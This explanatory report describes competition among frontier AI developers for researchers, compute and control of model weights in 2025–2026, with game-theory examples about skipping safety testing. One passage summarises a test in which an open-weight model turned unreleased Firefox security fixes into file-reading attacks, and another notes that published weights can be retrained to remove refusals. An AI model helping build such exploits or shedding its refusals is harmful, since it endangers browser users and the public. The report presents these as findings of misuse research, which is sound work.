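# Competition for AI talent, compute and control of models

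## Who is competing in AI, and for what?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence. They compete for experienced researchers, who are few, and for enormous computing power, which is always in short supply. They also compete with governments and outsiders over who controls their AI models. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date, like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A company that trains such models is a *frontier developer*, or "lab".

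### The competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, depend almost entirely on their AI businesses. Google, whose DeepMind division develops the Gemini models, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, can fund their AI work from advertising. xAI makes the Grok models. The best-known Chinese developers include the online retailer Alibaba and the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot, and France has Mistral AI. All of them want users, and most want paying customers. Several, most explicitly OpenAI, also want to build AI that can do most of the work people do and to influence how it is introduced.

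Most developers depend on other companies for their chips, and many rent their data centres too. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of these chips as a "cloud" service. Google also trains its own models and designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Some suppliers also invest in developers. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, put €1.3 billion into Mistral, according to the London research institute Chatham House.

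Governments buy AI, regulate it and compete with one another over it. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform to give its three million staff access to models from several American developers. China goes further in principle, since under its doctrine of "civil–military fusion" the state expects private companies to help modernise the army. Most other states have no hope of leading and instead want *sovereign AI*, meaning enough computing power and software, at home or from trusted partners, that no foreign government can cut them off. Japan subsidises domestic cloud capacity for this reason, and India has set up a fund for home-grown military and civilian technology. Europe has reason to worry, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of its cloud storage market. In a March 2026 poll that Chatham House cites, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible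 that Washington might suddenly restrict their access to critical technology.

University groups, small companies and hobbyists, with neither a state nor a frontier lab behind them, run and adapt models that developers have published. Criminals can use the same models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a test of how such a model might be misused. Epoch's researchers gave a freely downloadable model, GLM 5.3, the security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions that could read files on a website visitor's computer. The attacks cost about $1,000 each, which a petty criminal could afford. The test ran offline, and the researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome.

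### From researchers to customers

Why these competitors fight over people, computing power and finished models becomes clear from the way a frontier model comes into being.

Building an AI model starts with researchers, who decide on its structure, choose and clean the text and other data it will learn from, and test ideas on small models before anyone risks a large sum on a big one. Much of what they know is practical and never published, such as which of many plausible changes works at scale, or why a training run goes wrong weeks after it starts. A company that wants this knowledge quickly has to hire someone who has it.

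Competitors also need *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. But data centres take a long time to build and connect to the grid, and chips reserved by one buyer are unavailable to others.

Training uses compute to produce a model. The model starts as a vast set of random numbers. It predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these steps, the model predicts well, which requires it to have learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Further training rewards it for useful answers and for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check.

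The numbers this process produces are called the *model weights*. They are the product, and they fit in a computer file. Producing them can cost a great deal of money, but copying them costs almost nothing, which is true of few other strategic assets. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model or retrain it, for example to remove its refusals to help with crimes. Most leading developers therefore keep their weights secret, but others publish them. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*.

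Last, the developer serves customers. This takes more compute, because the customer's text must pass through the model's weights to produce each answer. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The income helps pay for the next round of researchers and chips.

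Talent, compute and weights can partly substitute for one another. Good researchers, for example, find ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues calculate that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yet Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. Skill probably explains part of why the gap is so small, but it cannot explain all of it, because American data centres also serve customers around the world and followers can learn from what leaders release.

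Compute can also replace some talent, now that AI agents write software and run experiments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising sharply. That spending buys compute to do work that programmers used to do, though the agents may be increasing programmers' output more than they reduce the number needed.

Finally, an organisation with a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to do the research or training itself. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's measure of general capability. The lag is six to seven months for cyberattack and defence, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An organisation with no AI researchers can therefore have a model close to the frontier of a few months earlier for the cost of running it. That cost is significant.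 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of a leading AI chip.

Each asset also helps a company get the others. Researchers want to work where they have chips to test their ideas. Investors and chip suppliers back teams of well-known researchers. A leading model brings in revenue that pays for researchers and chips. A company that falls behind in one will therefore probably struggle to get the other two, which helps to explain why companies bid so high for each.

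### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and Google is third. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it and Fable 5.2 now top the index together. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) uses a different index and ranks Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, third. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 19.3 per cent on 206 very hard tasks from fields such as chip design,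 law and biology, against 16.4 for Fable 5.2 and 10.9 for Google's best model. The Chinese developers, of which Alibaba and Moonshot released new models in November, are behind these three companies, as is Meta, which competes mainly on price. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the top two, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

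### Competition and races

People commonly call this competition a race. Strictly, a *race* is a contest in which only the first to arrive gets the prize, so each side gains from speed. But in ordinary commercial competition, a company that arrives second with a cheaper or better product still earns money, and often more than the pioneer.

Much of the AI business looks ordinary by this test. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands repeatedly. According to Epoch AI's list of record-holders, Google took it from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, but OpenAI regained it 23 days later and held it until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place, and within three weeks Anthropic held it alone. None of these leads shut out the other companies. The companies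 also compete on price. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below its predecessor, and Google charges less than half as much per token for Gemini 4 Neon.

However, these changes in the lead don't show whether one developer could eventually gain a permanent lead. The usual suggestion is that this could happen through AI that does AI research. If the leader's models helped to build better models, which helped to build better ones still, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend would have predicted, and Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's own contributions could speed up progress, but they rightly call the score a single data point. A developer that expects the winner to take all will hurry even if that expectation is wrong.

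### Two companies and four outcomes

Even without such a prize, competition can push companies into choices that they all regret. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard way of showing this. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each can take care, which means months of safety testing, or go fast and skip most of it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

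| | B takes care | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The same rule produces all four outcomes. Each company starts with 3. A company that goes fast adds 1 to its own result because it reaches customers sooner. It also takes 2 from its rival, which loses those customers and suffers if an accident discredits the industry.

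If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by taking care and 2 by going fast. Going fast is better for A by 1 in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had taken care.

Both companies going fast is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. If A alone switched to care, it would drop from 2 to 1. Both would be better off if both took care, but that is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 3 to 4 by going fast while the other took care. The cause is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that a party does not count when it acts. A counts the 1 it gains from speed and ignores the 2 that B loses. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

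A similar pattern appears in the benchmark results. Anthropic and OpenAI run filters that block some requests in cybersecurity and biology, and Kan and colleagues found that these filters lower both companies' overall scores. They think Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology because its two rivals refuse more requests. A company that loosened its filters alone would climb the ranking, but if all of them did, the ranking might barely change while the danger grew. The leading companies have kept their filters, however, so speed cannot always be the better choice in practice. Reputation, fear of lawsuits or conviction may change the payoffs.

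The table also leaves out four features of the real contest, which do not all favor the same outcome. One is that more than two companies are competing. If five companies follow the same rule and each fast one takes 2 from every rival, each ends up with −4 when all go fast, while a company still gains only 1 by going fast. Adding companies raises the stakes and increases the number that have to hold back.

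Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. A company that goes fast today gains 1 once, but if its rival then goes fast too, it loses 1 in every later round compared with both being careful. That can be enough reason to hold back, provided there are later rounds. In a strict race, winning ends the game, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters a company from going fast.

Companies also differ in how far ahead or behind they are. A company with a half-year lead can test a model for an extra month and still be well ahead, but a company with a 23-day lead could lose it by doing the same. A company far behind may think it has little to lose by taking risks.

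The table's most serious omission is the public, including the Firefox users whose files an AI-built attack could expose. Suppose that each company that goes fast does 3 units of harm to the public. If both go fast, the companies are 2 units worse off in total than if both take care, and the public is 6 units worse off. An agreement between A and B to take care would still protect the public here, because both companies also benefit from it. But if going fast added 3 to a company's own result instead of 1, each company would get 4 when both go fast and 3 when both take care. The companies would then have no dilemma and nothing to negotiate about, and the public would still suffer 6 units of harm.

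## How do AI companies compete for researchers?

AI companies compete for researchers with pay, shares, computing power and a say in what gets built. Some also pay a start-up hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, largely to get its founders. The largest offers go to a few hundred people who have already trained large models elsewhere.

### Why a few hundred people cost so much

These researchers are valuable because they have unpublished know-how, which Chinese researchers call the "recipe": how large to make the model, how to mix the data, in what order to train, and which tricks keep a run from failing. They learn it through expensive mistakes. The compute for one full experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan or more (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million), according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现. Few companies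 can afford that, so few people get the practice. A headhunter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training project, in which a model first learns to predict text.

An invented example shows how a researcher could be worth tens of millions of dollars. Company A spends $1 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds ways to produce the same models with 3 per cent less compute. That saves $30 million a year, or $120 million over a four-year contract. At a company that spends $10 million a year on compute, the same improvement would save $300,000 a year. This helps to explain why top pay has risen along with data-centre budgets. However, the calculation overstates the researcher's value, because Company A would otherwise have hired someone else. If the next-best candidate would save 2 per cent, the researcher adds only $10 million a year.

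Now suppose A has a rival, B, and there is no next-best candidate. Whichever company hires the researcher gains $30 million a year, and the other loses $20 million because its models fall behind. A should then be willing to pay her up to $50 million a year, because at that price it loses $20 million, the same as if B hired her. The same limit applies to B. If they bid each other up to that limit, the researcher gets $50 million a year and both companies are $20 million worse off than if neither had hired her.

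The commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, thinks buyers base the largest offers on what they would lose if a competitor got the person. Some companies openly try to deprive rivals of key people. An employee of a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed a rival's ten most important people and approached all of them. If they refused to join, it encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help find investors, because the rival would lose them either way.

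### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta made the best-known attempt to buy a place at the frontier. In 2025 it set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and paid about $15 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run the division. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, visited some researchers at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from its competitors, including ten from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

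Nobody has confirmed what Meta paid the researchers it hired. Press reports put the largest signing bonuses at $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann agreed, adding that the sums were cheap next to the value the companies were creating. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Both sides could be right, because the packages included a bonus, a salary and Meta shares, and could total $100 million on paper with a much smaller bonus. Some of the shares depended on performance and on staying for more than four years. Meta also disputes other reports of $300 million over four years, according to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

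Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. He said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, OODA Loop reports.

Meta has had trouble keeping people. It split the new division into four groups within two months, and several recruits soon left. In June 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open discontent in a separate AI unit of 6,500 employees, where managers had assigned skilled engineers to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta has also offered resigning senior engineers between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares to stay, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*. The largest amounts went to people with job offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. One engineer showed Meta's offer to Google,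 got a better one and left.

### Hiring a start-up's staff without buying it

In a *licence-and-hire deal*, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Google did this in 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while at Google. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release the chatbot he had helped to build. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence, and Shazeer and his co-founder returned to Google. By one count, there have been at least six deals of roughly this kind, worth more than $40 billion together.

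| Year | Buyer | Start-up | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | Nearly the whole team |
| 2024 | Amazon | Adept | $330 million | Founders and key staff |
| 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Two founders |
| 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | $15 billion, including a 49 per cent stake | Chief executive |
| 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Core team |
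| 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | Chief executive |

These deals are quick partly because they avoid merger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company must notify the competition authorities and wait before making a large acquisition in the United States. Buyers do not treat a non-exclusive licence combined with a set of job offers as an acquisition. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that his agency was starting to check whether such deals were "an attempt to get around" the review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). He added that no single rule could settle which deals companies must report, though the FTC might issue guidance. *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises clients to consider recording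 why they did not report a deal. The following month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department to stop companies from avoiding review this way. By early November neither agency had announced a result.

Ordinary employees who stay behind may get little for their share options, because the licence fee goes first to debts and to investors with priority. According to 宁明亮Seerning, who cites court documents, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and Disney set the opening bid for part of Character.AI's remaining technology at $20 million. Shazeer had left Google again by then.

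### Who is gaining researchers

On 18 June 2026 Shazeer, by then co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. A day later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the following Monday. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, attributes the fall to the departures, although markets around the world were falling at about the same time. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found a start-up with three colleagues.

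Neither Shazeer nor Jumper has given a reason. Kahn doubts that it was money, since Shazeer had probably already made hundreds of millions of dollars and Jumper never seemed driven by it. Other DeepMind staff complained to Nolan that a research laboratory had turned into a product team (*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind also now delays some papers by six months so that competitors can't use them, which makes it less attractive to scientists who want to publish. But money matters to many people. In October 2025 OpenAI let employees sell shares before any stock-market listing. More than 600 sold a total of about $6.6 billion in shares, and 75 reached the limit of $30 million each. A source told Axios that Amodei worries that newcomers join Anthropic for the money (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

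The firm Zeki Data uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired two. In 2025, the number hired for each person who left was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

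This ratio makes fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff than they are. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year. If one hires 20 people and the other 200, their ratios are 2 and 20, although they are equally good at keeping staff. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent.

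Retention rates avoid this problem. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The share was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 at DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. These figures are older than both Meta's hiring drive and DeepMind's recent losses. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

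People in AI, which counts research scientists through their LinkedIn profiles, has more recent figures, reported by 宁明亮Seerning. In the year to August 2026, Meta hired 778 and lost 785. Zeki's far better figure of 3 to 1 is for 2025 and includes engineers. At Anthropic, the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years, mostly because the research staff grew by roughly 150 per cent in a year. That growth would make about 60 per cent of the staff new even if nobody had left. People in AI puts the share of newcomers at nearly three-quarters, so some of them probably replaced people who had left.

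### The Chinese market

Pay has also risen sharply in China. An ordinary AI researcher at a large company now expects at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year, up from 1 million 12 months ago, according to 智能涌现. Each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan, and a few stars get over 100 million. Doctoral students on the most sought-after internships earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

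ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, to lead its model team, Seed. But ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. ByteDance therefore keeps two similar teams in some core areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. Recruiters tell Chinese researchers at OpenAI that they are among hundreds there but could run a department in China.

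DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls keeping the team together the company's greatest risk. He gives employees share options, sets no performance targets and leaves about half the working day for their own ideas. One recruiter told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that core staff rarely left DeepSeek, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek's V4 technical report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers among them as having left, according to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. That's only about 3 per cent, but leading contributors to DeepSeek's earlier models have also gone to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance.

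### Universities and visas

The companies also hire the people who train new researchers. *The Atlantic* counted more than 80 professors who had left American universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic over the past few years (cited in 钟, 2026, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*). Some were mathematicians, physicists, economists or philosophers. SignalFire (2026) reports that twelve large American technology companies hire about 65 per cent fewer new graduates than in 2019. Training a beginner is expensive, and a competitor may hire that person as soon as he or she becomes productive. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, which keeps experienced people scarce.

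Governments influence the supply of researchers through visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, if the worker is outside the country. Two weeks later China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers, who can apply without an employer's sponsorship. The American fee is trivial for a company hiring a researcher worth $30 million a year, but it may equal a year's salary for a junior researcher at a university or small start-up. It will probably do little to redirect famous researchers, but it could keep out some junior researchers who would later have become famous. The K visa makes it easier to enter China, though Chinese companies still have far less compute to offer than American ones.

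### How job moves spread methods

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. Zhou Chang led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text. After he moved to ByteDance in 2024, the company made rapid progress in the same area, and this work became the basis of its successful video model, Seedance. This year a main contributor to the coding abilities of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot and did similar work on Kimi K3. People in the industry told 智能涌现 that candidates even reveal methods in job interviews. Such moves make it harder for any company to keep a lead, and they may partly explain why Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

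American law only partly prevents this. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An employee who copies files to take to a competitor therefore risks a lawsuit. But employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, and it's often hard to distinguish these from trade secrets. A former employer can also rarely prove what someone told new colleagues in conversation. Companies sue despite these difficulties. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

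In many places, employers can also use non-compete clauses, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes almost all such clauses void, so a researcher there can resign and join a competitor immediately. California's ban can't fully explain why researchers move so often, because Chinese researchers also move often, even though Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation.

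### Does talent decide the contest?

Meta hired the most expensive people but is still behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it might have been further behind without them. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI leaders founded, raised about $2 billion. By August 2026 it had lost four co-founders within a year, and few research projects benefit when people leave that quickly. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the four, moved to Meta and then decided to leave after waiting for it to launch its new Muse models. Luke Metz went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI early in 2026 and on to Meta in August, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

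Google, by contrast, has risen in the rankings while losing researchers. In June, when Shazeer and Jumper left, its models often ranked outside the top five. By November, Gemini 4 Neon was third, despite further departures in August. It's too early to say the losses did no harm, though, because a model released in November draws on work from months earlier.

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that talent matters, since it attracts many researchers and has one of the two best models. But researchers may be joining because the company is already successful, and they want plenty of compute and shares that may soon be worth much more. A company can't reach the frontier without experienced researchers. Once it has enough of them, keeping the team together and giving it chips probably matters more than hiring another star.

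AI that does research could reduce what these researchers are worth to companies. Some researchers told Axios that they wanted to earn as much as possible now, before AI takes over more of their work and weakens their bargaining position. But the effect also depends on how much companies spend on compute. If AI agents could find nine-tenths of the savings in the earlier example, the researcher would add 0.3 per cent instead of 3. She would still save the company $30 million a year if its annual compute budget had meanwhile grown from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the agents could find all the savings, she would add nothing, whatever the size of the budget.

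## Why do AI companies ally with their suppliers and rivals to get compute?

AI companies ally with suppliers and even rivals because compute is scarce and the companies that control it want long commitments in return. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Much of that money will go to companies that own part of Anthropic, sell competing models, or do both.

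### Why companies reserve compute years ahead

Producing compute takes a long chain of companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside each processor and feeds it data. Other companies assemble the chips into racks and build data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and enough cooling to run the chips.

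A company's scarcest input limits how much compute it can run. A company with enough chips to use 100 megawatts but a grid connection for 60 can run only 60 megawatts' worth of chips. More money can't quickly fix a shortage, because new chip factories and power lines take years to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that an empty field can't replace a site that already has power, permits and equipment. Shortages also affect buyers outside AI. Apple has raised the prices of some Macs and iPads because of memory and chip costs, according to *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026).

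Suppliers are reluctant to build all this without orders, so developers have to order before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei has said that a company that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile. Growth should beat such a forecast about nine times in ten.

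In 2026 demand for Anthropic's coding agent took the company by surprise, and it rushed to find more computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but would have made an operating profit if the short-term compute had cost 12 per cent less.

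### Investments that come back as revenue

Cloud companies often invest in a developer that agrees to buy their services. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). The previous November, Microsoft had offered to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure (*Anthropic IPO Preview*).

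Critics call such deals circular. One dollar might travel like this, with invented costs:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays the $1 to Amazon's cloud division for compute.
3. Amazon spends 60 cents on providing the compute, and reports $1 of revenue and 40 cents of profit.

Amazon has its dollar back, and has in effect bought $1 of shares with compute that cost it 60 cents. This is a bargain if Anthropic prospers. If Anthropic fails, Amazon writes off the $1 of shares, for a net loss of 60 cents after its earlier 40-cent profit on the compute. Until then, the dollar looks like revenue from an outside customer, so Amazon's shareholders may overestimate the demand for AI.

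Most of the money in the actual deal can't be circular in this way. Amazon has invested or offered at most $33 billion, including $8 billion before 2026. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon has grown to $110 billion, so at least $77 billion must come from Anthropic's customers, lenders or other investors.

Some circular deals involve more companies. Kitson reports that Hut 8, a bitcoin miner, is building a data centre in Texas that Nvidia will lease. Lambda, a cloud start-up, will pay Nvidia for access to it, and Anthropic will pay Lambda under a six-year deal worth $35 billion. Nvidia has also invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Lambda, Nvidia's shares in both companies would lose value, and Lambda might stop paying Nvidia, which would still owe rent to Hut 8.

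### Fixed contracts and borrowed credit

Under a *take-or-pay contract*, the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has such a contract with Google and must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised, and similar terms apply to Amazon, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. The buyer therefore bears the risk of weak demand, but the supplier may still not be paid if the buyer goes bankrupt, which is a serious risk with a young company.

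Chip suppliers can help AI companies get compute by using their own good credit to reassure lenders. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic arranged to get more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs without buying them. Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company created for the deal. That company buys the chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits when TPUs sell, backs $30 billion of the loans, with its liability reportedly capped at $29 billion. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the backed loans but demanded 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not back. Broadcom's backing explains only part of that gap, because the lenders it covers are also repaid first.

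Suppose Anthropic defaulted when it still owed $20 billion on the loans Broadcom backs and $4 billion on the others, and the chips then sold for $8 billion. Broadcom would have to pay $12 billion, and the investors without its backing would get nothing. The most likely reason for Anthropic to default is a collapse in demand for AI. In that case the chips would probably sell for little, and Broadcom would also be losing chip orders.

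Google offers similar support for buildings. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own if the tenants default, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. The guarantees help Google compete with Nvidia in selling chips, because lenders will then finance the buildings that house Google's chips.

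One of these buildings is at Lake Mariner, where the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent. TeraWulf must finish the construction, after which the cloud company Fluidstack pays the rent and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease or pay towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

The $44 billion is a maximum. If tenants defaulted on a tenth of it and Google recovered half by using the buildings itself, Google would lose $2.2 billion, which it could easily afford. But if demand for AI collapsed, many tenants would default at once, just when Google had the least use for more data centres.

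Custom chips also tie developers and suppliers together. A company has to spend heavily on designing a chip before it can use any. If the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying Nvidia's, the company needs 100,000 chips to break even. An order from a big developer makes that investment much safer, and 陆 counts wider use of Amazon's own chips among the benefits of its deal with Anthropic. The cloud company bears the risk that its design is poor. The developer has to adapt its software to the chip, which makes switching to another chip expensive.

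### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It has committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 2026. In return it received a share of OpenAI's revenue, rights to its technology and a customer that could not easily switch to another provider.

OpenAI has since bought its way out of most of the exclusivity. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged exclusivity on new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy from others if Microsoft declined to supply it (Microsoft, 2025). That October, Microsoft gave up this right too, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's reorganisation that month left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

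The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These rights cover the model weights, so Microsoft doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill to keep offering the models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The same finding would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the claim.

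In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed much of that conflict. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

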